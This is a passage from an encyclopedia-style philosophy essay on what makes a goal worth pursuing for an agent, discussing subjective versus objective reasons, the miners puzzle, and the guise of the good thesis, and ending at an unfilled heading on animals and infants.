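# What is worth pursuing for an agent: subjective and objective readings, and the role of functional success

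## Two readings of "worth pursuing"

Metaethics is the part of philosophy that studies what value and reasons are, rather than which particular things are valuable. One of its questions is what makes a person right or wrong in thinking that a goal, such as a degree, revenge or a quiet house by the sea, is worth pursuing. Philosophers have long disagreed about the answer. Plato and Aristotle connected action with reasons, and in the eighteenth century David Hume and Immanuel Kant gave radically different accounts of how far reason can guide what people do. Over the past sixty years, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) recounts, philosophers have shifted their attention from the faculty of reason to reasons, the considerations that count for or against doing something. They also disagree about how far the subject extends beyond human beings. A heart can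 pump well or badly and a thermostat can hold a temperature or fail to, but it is an open question whether working well in this way amounts to having a good of one's own.

### Agents, ends and reasons

In the ordinary philosophical sense, an agent is a being that acts intentionally. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes an intention as a state in which the agent's conception of an action guides the body's movements as the action unfolds. Intentions and beliefs call for different responses when they don't match the world. Someone who believes she went shopping on Wednesday should give up that belief if she finds that she didn't, whereas someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday and hasn't yet gone should keep the intention and go. A goal is whatever the intention aims at, such as a full larder, or the trip itself if she enjoys shopping.

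The trip is an end for the person who enjoys shops, but for the person who wants a full larder it is a means, something she does for the sake of something else. A final good is something worth pursuing as an end, and not only as a means. Bernard Williams points out in *Internal and external reasons* (1979) that finding means is only part of practical thinking. A person who wants an entertaining evening still has to decide what would make for one, which is a question about what the end consists in.

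"Reason" is ambiguous too. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude. A motivating reason is one that someone actually acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for her to introduce it. If she does so because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that is her motivating reason, but it does not count in favour of the tax for someone in her office. Normative reasons can also conflict. If a joke is funny but will embarrass someone, the speaker has a reason to tell it and a reason not to, and what they ought to do depends on whether one outweighs the other.

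Being good also differs from being good for someone. A judge can agree that a short prison sentence is good for the burglar but deny that it is good without qualification. So a goal might be worth pursuing because reaching it would be good for the agent, or because reaching it would be good without qualification. Inferring either from the other requires an argument.

### Regarding a goal as worthwhile, and being right to

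Someone who says that the chess club's trophy is "worth pursuing" for a friend may mean that the friend thinks it is worth the evenings he will spend pursuing it. This is the subjective reading, and its truth depends only on what goes on in the friend's mind. The speaker may instead mean that the friend is right to think so, which is the objective reading.

We can speak of being right here because some attitudes can fit or fail to fit their objects. Wodak (2019), in *An Objectivist's Guide to Subjective Reasons*, illustrates this with a contrast from Judith Jarvis Thomson. Belief has a correctness condition, since it is correct to believe something just when it is true, but dizziness has none, since nothing deserves dizziness. Admiration, like belief, can be correct or incorrect. In Wodak's example, Fitz admires Gödel for theorems that Gödel in fact stole from a man named Schmidt. Fitz's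 admiration is understandable but incorrect. Regarding a goal as worth pursuing seems to be an attitude of the same sort.

The standard example that separates the two readings comes from Williams. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Does he have a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it? Williams finds it very odd to say that he does, and natural to say that he has no reason but thinks he does. But he also notes that if the man drinks it, his desire and belief explain what he did in the way that reasons explain actions, and the explanation would take the same form if the belief were true. Williams does not conclude from this that the man has a reason, because talk of reasons would then concern only explanation, whereas it should also bear on the agent's rationality, on what he could correctly conclude by deliberating.

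His rule is that a desire gives no reason for an action if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong that the action would serve the desire. The petrol example illustrates both conditions. The man wants to drink what is in this bottle only because he mistakes it for gin. His desire for gin does not depend on that mistake, but drinking the petrol will not satisfy it.

So the man is wrong to think the drink is worth having, but he is not irrational. Schroeder (2018), in *Getting Perspective on Objective Reasons*, retells the story to separate an "ought" of rationality from an "ought" of advisability. The man ought to take a sip in the first sense but ought not to in the second, since nobody who knew what was in the glass would advise him to drink it.

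An agent can also fail to see that something is worth pursuing. In *Can Objectivists Account for Subjective Reasons?* (Wodak 2017), a blue pill would cure Anna's disease, but she believes that only the red pill would. Taking the blue pill is worth her while, though she doesn't regard it so. Wodak uses the example to show that a fully informed friend should advise her according to the facts and recommend the blue pill, but should decide whether to criticise her according to what she believes, and so should not blame her for reaching for the red one.

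Regarding a goal as worthwhile is also not quite the same as pursuing it. Wallace and Kiesewetter mention a person who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should get back to a conference paper. According to the guise of the good thesis, even that extra hour must seem good to the person in some respect.

### Two ways of being wrong

The gin drinker is wrong about what is in his glass, but he may be right that a gin and tonic is worth having, and smelling the drink would correct his mistake. Mistakes about what a goal will bring are of the same kind but harder to detect. Williams describes an agent who thinks he has reason to promote some development because he hasn't sufficiently imagined what it would be like. He loses his desire for it once he has a more concrete sense of what it would involve, perhaps with other people's help.

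No amount of such correction would remove a mistake about worth. Williams uses Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family urges him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life. He and his family need not disagree about what soldiers do or who his ancestors were. Suppose the family wears him down and he comes to regard upholding its military honour as worth devoting his life to. If it is not, he is wrong about its worth even though he has the ordinary facts right.

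That "if" is contentious, and Williams is sceptical of claims that something is worth pursuing regardless of what a person cares about. In his view, Owen has a reason to enlist, as his family claims, only if he could reach that conclusion by deliberating soundly from motivations he already has. The line between the two errors is also not always sharp. Someone who loses interest in a goal after imagining it vividly may have learned a fact about it, or may have stopped overrating something he already knew, and often he can't tell which.

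### What "objective" can mean

Philosophers use "objective" in several senses, three of which matter for goals. The weakest is correctness, which means that an agent cannot make a goal worthwhile just by thinking it is. The objective reading requires only this sense. Attitude-independence is stronger and means that a goal's worth does not depend on what the agent wants or would want. Validity for others means that a goal's worth gives other agents a reason to respect or promote it.

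A person can be correct or mistaken about what is worth choosing even when its worth depends on his own tastes and gives nobody else a reason to care. McGinn, in *Are There Subjective Reasons?*, observes that a liking for coffee gives one person a reason to choose coffee but gives a tea drinker no reason to make the same choice. If the coffee lover picks the cup on the left, thinking it is coffee, when it is tea, he is wrong that it was the one worth choosing. Yet the tea drinker has no reason to care which cup the coffee lover gets. (McGinn would call the coffee lover's reason "subjective", meaning that it is relative to one person's preferences. This is another use of the word, unrelated to whether he can be mistaken.) On Williams's account, all reasons depend on the agent's own motivations, but an agent may still believe falsely that he has a reason, or fail to know of one that he has.

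Williams's example of a man who needs medicine but consistently and persuasively denies any interest in preserving his health illustrates attitude-independence. People tend to go on saying that he has reason to take the medicine. Some of them probably think that at some level he must really want to be well. Those who no longer think this but still say he has a reason are claiming that the medicine is worth taking regardless of what he wants. This doesn't imply that a stranger has any reason to make sure he takes it, because the claim may be only that recovery would be good for him.

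A goal can be valid for others without being attitude-independent. A grandmother wants to finish her memoirs, and her children and grandchildren want her to have what she wants. Her goal gives them a reason to help, but every reason in this case depends on what someone wants. Evers's *Humean agent-neutral reasons?* discusses a bolder claim by Mark Schroeder, who defends a "Humean" theory on which a person's reasons depend on her desires. Schroeder maintains that this theory leaves room for genuinely agent-neutral reasons, which are reasons for anyone at all.

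"There is a reason to save the forest" does not mention anyone in particular. Many philosophers treat such impersonal statements as basic and use them to explain personal ones, such as "there is a reason for Ann to save the forest." Schroeder (2007), in *Reasons and agent-neutrality*, instead explains impersonal statements in terms of personal ones. If he is right, moving from "this is worth pursuing for her" to "this is worth pursuing" adds a claim about other people that needs its own argument, though ordinary phrasing can hide this.

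Wallace and Kiesewetter define realism about practical reason as the view that there are facts about what people have reason to do, prior to and independent of their deliberations. Expressivists deny this and hold that a judgement that something is worth doing expresses a desire, sentiment or plan. Realism in this sense is weaker than attitude-independence, though the two are easily confused. Wallace and Kiesewetter count Schroeder among the realists, although on his theory the facts about a person's reasons involve her desires. She does not settle what she wants by deliberating, so she can discover or miss facts about her reasons even when they depend on her desires.

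### Subjectivism belongs to the objective reading

Subjectivism is the theory that an agent's actual or idealised attitudes make goals worth pursuing. It is easily confused with the subjective reading, which is a way of interpreting a sentence. Subjectivism is one answer to the question of what makes it correct to regard a goal as worth pursuing, which arises only on the objective reading.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a simple example from Schroeder. Ronnie wants to dance, and there will be dancing at the party. That fact is a reason for him to go because it helps explain why going would get him something he wants. If the hosts cancel the music without telling him, Ronnie will still regard the party as worth the journey, but a subjectivist will say that he is mistaken, as Williams says of the man with the petrol. If subjectivism were the same as the subjective reading, Ronnie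 could not be mistaken, since he does regard the party as worth the journey. Opponents of subjectivism also accept the subjective reading, since they agree that Ronnie sees the party that way. They disagree with the subjectivist about whether his wanting to dance could be what makes him right when he is right.

### Belief, evidence and fact

Suppose rescuers search a collapsed building for survivors, not knowing that nobody inside is alive. The search was surely worth making given the evidence they had, but it could achieve nothing. Nobody here is confused about the value of saving lives, yet whether the search was correct still depends on whether we judge it by the rescuers' evidence or by all the facts.

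*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) discusses a sharper case, taken from Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and flood water is coming. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block one, the water goes down the other and kills anyone in it. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns. In Shaffer's version, the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft.

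| Action | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Expected number saved at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, and they expect most reasonable moral theories to agree. If the probability that the miners are in A is *p*, blocking A saves 10*p* miners on average. Blocking neither shaft saves nine for certain, so blocking A saves more on average only when *p* is above 0.9.

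Suppose the miners are in B and the evidence is evenly balanced between A and B, but the foreman is certain, on a hunch, that they are in A. He ought to block A relative to his belief, block neither relative to the evidence, and block B relative to the facts.

The subjective reading differs from all of these standards, even the one relative to belief. A rescuer might believe that the odds are even, care only about the number of lives saved, and still regard blocking A as the thing to do. He would then be wrong even relative to his own beliefs. Standards relative to belief, evidence and fact are all ways of specifying what "correct" means.

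G. E. Moore held, roughly, that the facts are what count and evidence is merely the best guide to them, so people may be justified in saying that they ought to do what is probably best. This works tolerably for the gin drinker but fails for the miners. As Kolodny and MacFarlane point out, the rescuers know for certain that blocking neither shaft is not the best action in light of all the facts, because blocking one of the shafts is. Moore's reply is doubtful even apart from the miners. A driver at a blind intersection may be nearly sure that no car is coming, so that speeding through is very probably the best action given all the facts, but she still ought to slow down. If the worst that could happen were a splash from a puddle, she might as well drive on, even though the probabilities and the ranking of outcomes could be exactly the same. A ranking leaves out how much worse the worst outcome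 is, and under uncertainty that difference can determine what she ought to do.

The fact-relative standard also has harsh results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Thomson's in which someone comes home and flips a light switch, which by an extraordinary coincidence causes a flash in the neighbour's house that badly burns the neighbour. Relative to all the facts, she ought not to have flipped the switch. Many philosophers, though not Thomson, find that hard to accept. Some conclude that a fact bears on what a person ought to do only if it falls within her epistemic perspective, for instance because she knows it or is in a position to know it.

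Advice favors the objective reading. Suppose the rescuers say that they ought to leave both shafts open, and someone who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The rescuers were already right about what their evidence supports, and she is not disputing that. Kolodny and MacFarlane object to the natural response that "ought" has two senses, one relative to the agent's information and the other to the facts. On that view, they argue, the adviser is talking past the rescuers, and her "No" makes no sense.

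Two senses would not be enough in any case. Schroeder shows this with four envelopes, of which Xiao may open one and keep what she finds. They contain $4,000, $5,000, $6,000 and nothing. Xiao knows only that the first holds the $4,000. The other three are worth $3,667 each on average, so she concludes she should take the first. Her friend Ying also knows that the second holds the $5,000. The remaining two are worth $3,000 each on average, so he concludes she should take the second. Zach knows what is in every envelope and thinks she should take the third. Each of them would be giving sensible advice. Yet Ying knows that his verdict follows neither from what Xiao believes nor from all the facts, and adding more envelopes would produce more verdicts like his.

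Kolodny and MacFarlane's own solution is to keep a single "ought" and change the logic. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A; if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B; and the miners are in one or the other. It seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, which contradicts the obvious conclusion that they ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane accept every premise but deny that modus ponens, the rule for inferring *q* from "if *p*, then *q*" and *p*, is valid in general. They argue that most everyday uses of the rule survive. Still, the change is drastic, which suggests that little is gained by just saying that "ought" has two meanings.

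### Do subjective reasons reduce to objective ones?

In this debate, an objective reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action or attitude. A subjective reason depends on the agent's perspective and bears on what it is rational for her to do. If a drinker believes that her glass contains gin when it actually contains petrol, she has a subjective reason to drink, but the fact that it contains petrol is an objective reason to put it down. Most people who work on the topic think that objective reasons are more basic and explain subjective ones. Wodak calls this view "objectivism". Kolodny and MacFarlane use that name for a different view, that people ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts.

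The main argument for connecting subjective and objective reasons is that doing so would unify them. Schroeder is interested in the idea that what a person ought to do depends on the balance of her reasons. Since there is an "ought" of rationality and an "ought" of advisability, there must be reasons behind each, and the idea would lose most of its appeal if the two sorts of reason were unrelated. In earlier work he proposed that a subjective reason is something the agent believes that would be an objective reason if it were true, and Parfit and Jonathan Way adopted their own versions of this view. For example, someone might believe that a snake will strike if and only if she stays near it, when in fact it will strike only if she runs. Her belief is false, but if it were true it would be an excellent reason to run, so she has a subjective reason to run.

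The view that a subjective reason is a belief that would be an objective reason if true runs into trouble when the agent is unsure. Wodak describes Carla, who knows that she will die painlessly unless she takes a purple pill. She thinks the pill is equally likely to cure her completely or kill her painfully. In fact it would kill her. Intuitively, Carla has a subjective reason to take the pill but no objective reason. Her subjective reason might be her belief that there is a 0.5 chance of a cure. But if that belief can be true at all, it is already true, so if its truth would make it an objective reason, she already has an objective reason to take the pill, contrary to the intuition. "The pill will cure her" is false and would be a good reason if it were true, but Carla does not believe it.

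Schroeder gives an example that supports the same conclusion. Bernadette has a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.2 that her gin and tonic is petrol. She should put it down, since no drink is worth a one-in-five chance of petrol. But she believes neither that it is petrol nor that it is gin, and objective reasons are supposed to be facts, of the kind that people believe. Nor is there some other ordinary proposition *q* such that believing *q* guarantees a credence of 0.2 in petrol. If *q* is consistent with the glass containing petrol, a person could be certain of both, and her credence in petrol would be 1. If *q* is consistent with the glass not containing petrol, she could be certain of both, and her credence in petrol would be 0. If *q* is consistent with neither, it is a contradiction.

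Schroeder responds by adopting expressivism about probability. On this view, believing that petrol is 0.2 likely is the same as having a credence of 0.2 in petrol, and such a belief can be true or false relative to a perspective. This restores the match between subjective and objective reasons and also allows for Ying's advice about the envelopes. But it makes objective reasons depend on perspective, so they are less objective than nearly everyone had assumed.

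Wodak agrees that subjective reasons reduce to objective ones but thinks that the usual reductions achieve too little. Defining nephrite as the mineral that people believe to be jadeite would connect the two concepts without showing that jade is one kind of stone. Defining subjective reasons as what the agent believes to be objective reasons is no better, he argues, because being believed to count in favour of something is not a way of counting in favour of it. His alternative starts from reasons for belief. The fact that something is so is an objective reason to believe it. Objective reasons also favour reliable methods of forming beliefs, even though these methods sometimes produce false ones. A belief formed by such a method has indirect objective support, and a subjective reason consists in that support. A reason for action then breaks down into a reason to desire some end and a reason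 to believe that the action is a means to it. The account also covers degrees of confidence, since they can be assessed for accuracy, so Carla's case is no longer a problem. On paper, this has fewer drawbacks than Schroeder's solution, but Wodak offers it as a schema, with much of the epistemology still to be filled in.

In *Subjective and Objective Reasons*, Sepielli is more concerned to separate the two notions than to unify them. He distinguishes Debaters, who ask whether reasons are objective or subjective, from Dividers, who accept both kinds and ask how they are related. In the 2000 NFL draft, the San Francisco 49ers chose the quarterback Giovanni Carmazzi, who never played in a regular-season game for them, ahead of Tom Brady, who became one of the greatest players in the sport. A Divider says that in one sense the 49ers should have taken Brady, and in another they were right not to.

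Sepielli's main argument for separating the two notions is that people need both to guide what they do. Someone who is sure that stopping for coffee will make her late asks what to do given that it will, while someone who is unsure has to ask what to do given that it might. These questions never conflict from the agent's own point of view, because once she is certain what she objectively ought to do, she doesn't need the second question, and while she is uncertain, she can't act on the objective "ought".

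Sepielli thinks an agent needs no third "ought" to decide between the objective and subjective ones, though a case of Frank Jackson's looks like a counterexample. A doctor, Jill, can prescribe drug A, which will relieve her patient's skin complaint without curing it. She can also prescribe drug B or drug C, but one would cure him and the other would kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. She is certain that A is not what she objectively ought to prescribe, and equally certain that she subjectively ought to prescribe it. Sepielli's reason is that when Jill judges that she should prescribe A, she has already taken into account that it is not the best drug for her patient. He compares this to a just distribution of goods among several people, which is no less just if it is nobody's first choice.

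One can keep the notions apart in this way and still define one in terms of the other, as Sepielli does. He holds that what a person subjectively ought to do is her best try at doing what she has objective reason to do. Wodak therefore counts him as an objectivist and brings the complaint about jade against him too. A failed attempt at a touchdown scores no points, and likewise a best try at following one's reasons does not itself count in favour of anything. This may not trouble someone who never thought that subjective reasons were a second way of counting in favour. A Debater objects instead that some practices seem to need a single verdict. If the 49ers' manager wonders whether he owes the fans an apology, it does not help him much to hear that he chose wrongly in one sense and rightly in another. Sepielli replies that one can ask directly when people should apologise, and that this is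 a matter for ethics. He may well be right, but that leaves the manager's question unanswered.

These accounts all work best for ignorance of fact and have much more trouble with beliefs about worth. Sepielli considers a character called Cain, whose credences are spread entirely over evil moral theories. A norm that took those credences at face value would almost surely recommend something evil, which plainly no one ought to do. Sepielli answers that people reasoning under uncertainty express their credences rather than report them, so a bystander can say that Cain's theories have almost no chance of being true and that Cain is simply wrong. Wodak holds fixed whether the end is in fact desirable, and puts reasons that depend on the agent's own view of its desirability into a separate class, which he calls "super-subjective". A false belief about the bottle is enough to make the gin drinker's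 sip reasonable, but it is far less clear that a false belief about what is worth having can make Cain's goals reasonable.

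## Whether pursuing a goal means taking it to be good

The guise of the good thesis holds that whatever an agent desires or intentionally pursues seems good to the agent in some respect. If the thesis is true, anyone who watches a friend train for a chess trophy can infer that the trophy, or the training, seems good to the friend. If it is false, people can pursue goals without regarding them as worthwhile at all, and what someone pursues is only a clue to what they think is worth pursuing.

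### What the thesis claims

"Good" has a wide sense here and need not mean morally good. Orsi (2015), in *The Guise of the Good*, treats it as a stand-in for more specific ideas, such as the beneficial, the agreeable, the beautiful and the lesser evil. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, points out that a psychopath may pursue what he thinks is good even if he is unmoved by what he thinks is morally good. The thing pursued also doesn't have to be good in fact. Someone with tired eyes who picks up an irritating saline solution, thinking it is eye drops, still sees a point in what he is doing, which is all the thesis requires.

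Thomas Hobbes held that people call "good" whatever they desire. That would make the thesis trivially true. Its supporters want to explain desire by the way things seem good to people, but Hobbes's definition explains "good" in terms of desire.

Supporters disagree about what the thesis covers. Joseph Raz applies it to intentions and intentional actions, though he allows exceptions. Jennifer Hawkins applies it only to desires, and Tenenbaum applies it to both. If a man has an urge that he never acts on, Hawkins's version requires that the urge involve something seeming good to him, but Raz's does not.

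They also disagree about what it is to take something to be good. Suppose Maria wants to swim. On the belief version, she believes that a swim would be good. On the appearance version, a swim seems good to her, whether or not she believes it would be, much as a stick seems bent in water. On the attitude version, wanting to swim is itself a way of taking swimming to be good, and she doesn't need any thought that contains the idea of goodness. In *The Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum compares this to belief. Someone who believes that it is raining takes it to be true that it is raining, and needs no extra belief about truth to do so.

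Some philosophers appeal to reasons instead of goodness. Alex Gregory argues that people who cannot name any good they are aiming at may still act on what they take to be good reasons. He adds that reasons for action are obviously connected with action, whereas goodness has no special connection with it. Raz replies that reasons depend on value, so a belief about reasons must ultimately refer to value too.

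### From Plato to Tenenbaum

Plato seems to argue in the *Protagoras* that nobody willingly refrains from pursuing what he knows to be good. Jessica Moss reads Aristotle as holding that all motivation involves an appearance of the desired object as good. Thomas Aquinas and other medieval philosophers expressed the thesis in Latin, saying that people desire whatever they desire *sub specie boni*, under the guise of the good. Kant called this an old formula of the schools and thought it certain, at least for people whose will is guided by reason. Hume seems to have rejected it, since he held that passions represent nothing.

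Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and the work of Donald Davidson brought the thesis back into discussion, although scholars dispute whether Anscombe accepted it. In 1979 Michael Stocker complained that philosophers overwhelmingly believed that only the good attracts. His paper and a later one by David Velleman did much to end that agreement. Tenenbaum's *Appearances of the Good* (2007) is among the most sweeping recent defences of the thesis.

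### The argument from intelligibility

Anscombe thought that an action is intentional when a certain kind of question "Why?" applies to it. If someone asks a man why he shot the sheriff, "to avoid arrest" is an answer of the right kind, and "because the pressure on the trigger released the bullet" is not. The main argument for the guise of the good starts from here:

1. Someone who acts intentionally can answer the question "Why?" by giving her reason.
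2. Her answer makes the action intelligible, as something that had a point for her.
3. An answer can do this only by bringing out something good that she saw in the action or in its results.
4. So whoever acts intentionally sees something good in what she is doing.

The third step is the controversial one. Tenenbaum supports it with the example of a woman pumping water. If she says that she wants the water to go another mile south, we still want to know why. If she says that it will reach children who otherwise have no clean water, we don't need to ask further. The obvious difference is that only the second answer identifies something good.

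Anscombe's own example is a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, not for anything, but just because he wants it. If he adds that philosophers have taught us people can want anything, and he happens to want this, Anscombe calls his reply "fair nonsense". Tenenbaum has some doubts about the example. A saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs, so perhaps the man sounds baffling only because he hasn't said what he wants to do with it. But Anscombe also describes someone who hunts out all the green books in his house and spreads them carefully on the roof, for no particular reason. This is still baffling, even though he has told us exactly what he is doing.

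Warren Quinn describes a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he comes across. He doesn't want to hear music or news, or get anything else from having a radio on. Quinn argues that this bare disposition does nothing to make the man's action reasonable, and Tenenbaum suggests that the man arguably isn't acting intentionally at all. Tenenbaum's suggestion is hard to accept, because the man presumably crosses the room, finds the switch and turns it, and would try again if his hand slipped. An opponent of the thesis can accept that such a want is very odd while insisting that it is possible and that the man knows what he is doing.

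Kieran Setiya attacks the third step. He imagines a father who runs from a burning house without warning or rescuing his family. The father can say that the danger is his reason for fleeing but not a good one. So it seems that a person who acts for a reason has to know what explains his action but doesn't have to think well of it. Tenenbaum replies that a person cannot always think about himself what others can consistently say about him. A friend can remark that Tom believes it is raining when it isn't, but Tom can hardly think, "I believe that it is raining, and it isn't." This comparison is of limited help, because the father's confession sounds ashamed rather than absurd. A defender of the third step might do better to say that the father sees something good in staying alive and denies only that it justifies leaving his family. If Setiya insists that the father sees nothing good even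 in staying alive, the case becomes much stranger than it first appeared.

### Weakness of will

Gary Watson describes a squash player who, during a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. The player may not believe that this would be good in any way. His case is a serious problem for the belief version, but the appearance version can explain it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to people who have measured them. Hitting the opponent could likewise still seem good to a player who knows that it isn't.

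Weakness of will, or *akrasia*, is a harder case because the agent acts on the desire. A student watches a whole season of her favourite series while believing it would be better to study for her exam. Some defenders answer that she need only see some good in watching, not more good than in studying. But a squash player who gives in to the urge to hit his opponent may see no good in doing so.

Davidson tried to solve the problem by distinguishing two judgements. The student judges that, given all the relevant considerations, it is best to study. She also judges, without qualification, that it is best to watch television. The two judgements are logically compatible, but holding both is irrational, which fits most people's view that weakness of will is irrational. Critics object that weak-willed people often act against their unqualified judgement too. Many students would say without qualification,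 even while watching television, that they should be studying.

Tenenbaum answers that the student makes no comparison in favour of watching. She concludes that watching is good from an appearance she has already discredited, as someone might irrationally form a belief on evidence he knows to be worthless. On the attitude version, this conclusion is not a belief, so she can hold it while believing that studying is best. The answer is consistent, but it leaves very little content in the idea of taking something to be good. The student might sincerely deny that there is anything good about watching, and the main evidence that she takes it to be good is that she is doing it.

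Peter Railton and Velleman raise a related objection, that the thesis is either false or trivial. If "good" means something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, not all action aims at it. If it means only "whatever people aim at", the thesis is uninformative. Philip Clark replies that the thesis can avoid both problems. He argues that everyone who deliberates may have to aim at a good life, even though "a good life" doesn't just mean whatever people deliberate about.

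### Depression and despair

Stocker also points to depressed people, who may judge that certain things are good but have no motivation to pursue them. Strictly, this is a problem for the converse claim, that whatever seems good to people moves them. A man who sees the good of a walk but stays indoors may still be pursuing only things that seem good to him. Tenenbaum also accepts the converse, so he needs an answer. He could say that the man still believes a walk would be good, but that it no longer seems good to him.

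In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) describes a case that bears on the original thesis. After a profound disappointment, a man thinks that any attempt to improve his life or the world is a sick delusion. He keeps the shades drawn, refuses invitations and smashes some crockery. He isn't trying to feel better, since that would seem to him as ludicrous as any other project. If smashing things struck him as good, even good for someone in despair, he would make a point of not doing it. He smashes the crockery because doing so seems utterly worthless, and Velleman maintains that he acts for a reason, because the smashing makes sense in light of his despair.

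One natural reply is that the man must get some satisfaction from the crash. Perhaps many people in his position do, but Velleman has described someone who would stop if he noticed any satisfaction. Defenders also say that someone who smashes things in anger may see something good in the act itself, even if he sees nothing good in its result. A jealous lover who tears up a photograph has no use for a torn photograph, but tearing it may seem good to him. This reply works well for the lover but is less convincing for the despairing man, whose reason for smashing the plates is that the act is worthless.

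### Wanting something because it is bad

Augustine recalls stealing pears as a boy and says his only motive for wickedness was wickedness itself. Milton's Satan goes further when he declares, "Evil be thou my Good." Anscombe thinks we can still ask Satan what is good about evil's being bad, and that he has an answer. He may condemn the good as slavish and inglorious, and value the freedom of a will that does not submit. Velleman objects that this makes him "a rather sappy Satan", who rejects goodness only for the sake of liberty and glory and so remains a lover of the good.

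Tenenbaum shrewdly replies that Satan is not attracted by foul-tasting food, badly played music or boring afternoons, although these are bad too. If badness as such attracted him, it is hard to see why he would be so selective. He seems to want what is morally bad, or bad in some other special way, and that leaves room for him to see something good in it. The reply works less well against Velleman's despairing man, who is much less selective and avoids anything good or constructive.

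Raz concedes more, since he regards perverse action as intelligible but degenerate, explained by the allure of contrariness rather than by reasons. David Sussman thinks that perverse people do act for reasons, but in a way that undermines their own agency, because they cut themselves off from the social life that sustains it. Others would treat the thesis like the statement that birds lay eggs, which is true even though many birds never lay any. Orsi's survey raises a difficulty for this comparison. When a gull lays no eggs, something in its genes or surroundings explains the exception, but it is not clear what the corresponding natural conditions of rational agency are, or which of them Satan lacked.

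### Velleman's alternative

Velleman suspects that philosophers came to believe that pursuing a goal means taking it to be good by conflating two accounts of action. Suppose a man wants to know the time, believes that looking at his watch will tell him, and looks. On one account, his desire and belief simply cause him to look. On the other, he is guided by something that counts in favour of looking. The two accounts seem not to match, because "I know the time" does not in itself favour looking at a watch over ignoring it. A man averse to knowing the time could have the same proposition in mind and ignore his watch.

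Davidson treats wanting something as a way of judging it good. A cook who wants to improve a stew in effect holds that improving its taste is desirable. Using this desire as one premise and his belief that sage will improve the taste as another, he can infer that adding sage is desirable.

Velleman agrees that someone who wants something regards it as "to be brought about", and he doesn't mind if people use the word "good" for this. But he denies that it is a judgement of value. People who fantasise about winning the lottery in a sense regard it as true that they have won, without judging that it is true. People tend to keep a belief only while the evidence supports it, because belief aims at truth, but they keep up a fantasy for as long as it excites or consoles them.

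Velleman argues that desire aims at the attainable. A person can desire only what looks like a possible future outcome, though she can wish for what seems impossible and hope for something that already seems to be the case. He finds no similar evidence that people have to drop a desire when its object turns out to be worthless. A person can therefore desire something without having checked whether it is worth pursuing. Velleman allows that having a desire may give a person a reason to act, but he denies that being moved by a desire is the same as being guided by a reason.

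He also supports this by comparing desire with belief. Nobody can believe the proposition "I am five inches taller than I really am", because belief aims at truth and the proposition's own wording implies that it is false. If desire aimed at the good, nobody could want something under the description "bad". People do, so he concludes that desire doesn't aim at the good.

This is a strong argument against anyone who models desire on belief. It is weaker against the appearance version, because appearances can conflict with what a person knows. Someone can say that the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer figure look unequal, and something she knows to be bad can likewise seem good to her without paradox. Defenders of this version still have to explain what happens when she acts. Tenenbaum compares intentions to beliefs, not to appearances, so the despairing man remains a problem for him even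 if perverse desires do not.

In later work Velleman proposed that action aims at self-understanding rather than the good. Tenenbaum asks why anyone should not give up a little self-understanding for a lot of money. If the aim of action sets the standard for acting well, there should be something wrong with that trade, and it is hard to say what. The view that action aims at the good avoids this problem, because an agent who has reason to prefer the money can count it as part of what is good. This is an advantage, but it depends on using "good" in a wide sense, which is also why the view can be accused of triviality.

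### Williams's "extra step"

Bernard Williams's objection, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), concerns ordinary wants rather than unusual cases like Satan and the despairing man. He was criticising the Kantian idea that rational agents must think of their own freedom as good simply because they have purposes. Williams replied that going from wanting something to thinking it good takes an "extra step". In *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, Orsi extracts three arguments from Williams's brief remarks.

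One objection to the view that pursuing a goal means taking it to be good concerns personal ends. Calling something good suggests, however vaguely, that other people could recognise it as good too. A person can want her team to win, or want to hurt a rival, without supposing that others could see this as good. Someone might answer that she must at least think it would be good for her. Orsi's argument from immediate ends is directed at this answer. What is good for a person concerns her longer-term interests or well-being, and people often want things without thinking that far ahead.

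The remaining argument concerns someone who sees value in only one of the things she desires. Orsi's example is a person who sees value only in a celibate, spiritual life but still wants sex. If every desire involved seeing value in its object, she would have to see some value in sex too, so she could not see value only in the celibate life. But it seems obvious that such a person could exist.

Defenders reply that she judges only the spiritual life to be good, while sex merely seems good to her. Orsi answers that seeming good is still a way of evaluating something, so on their account she faces a conflict of values, when she was supposed to face only a conflict of motives. This answer is not decisive, because a person who has dismissed an appearance of value need not be divided about what is valuable. Similarly, someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines does not have conflicting opinions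 about their length, even though the lines still look unequal. Orsi's objection to the attitude version is stronger. If wanting sex counts as taking it to be good, yet involves no evaluation that could conflict with her values, the word "good" seems to add nothing.

Orsi also considers whether defenders could find a kind of goodness that fits personal and immediate ends. They might suggest that something can be good for me here and now, without implying anything about other people or times. Orsi thinks philosophers would be inventing this notion to rescue the theory. Defenders might instead say that the agent sees the thing as valuable because she values it. But if someone asks what is good about it and she replies, "I find it good", the natural response is to ask what she finds good about it.

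Orsi admits that the arguments from personal and immediate ends rest on intuitions, which we might give up for a theory that explained enough. He thinks the case of the person with one valued desire is harder to explain away, though even there he claims only to have shifted the burden of proof.

### Animals and infants

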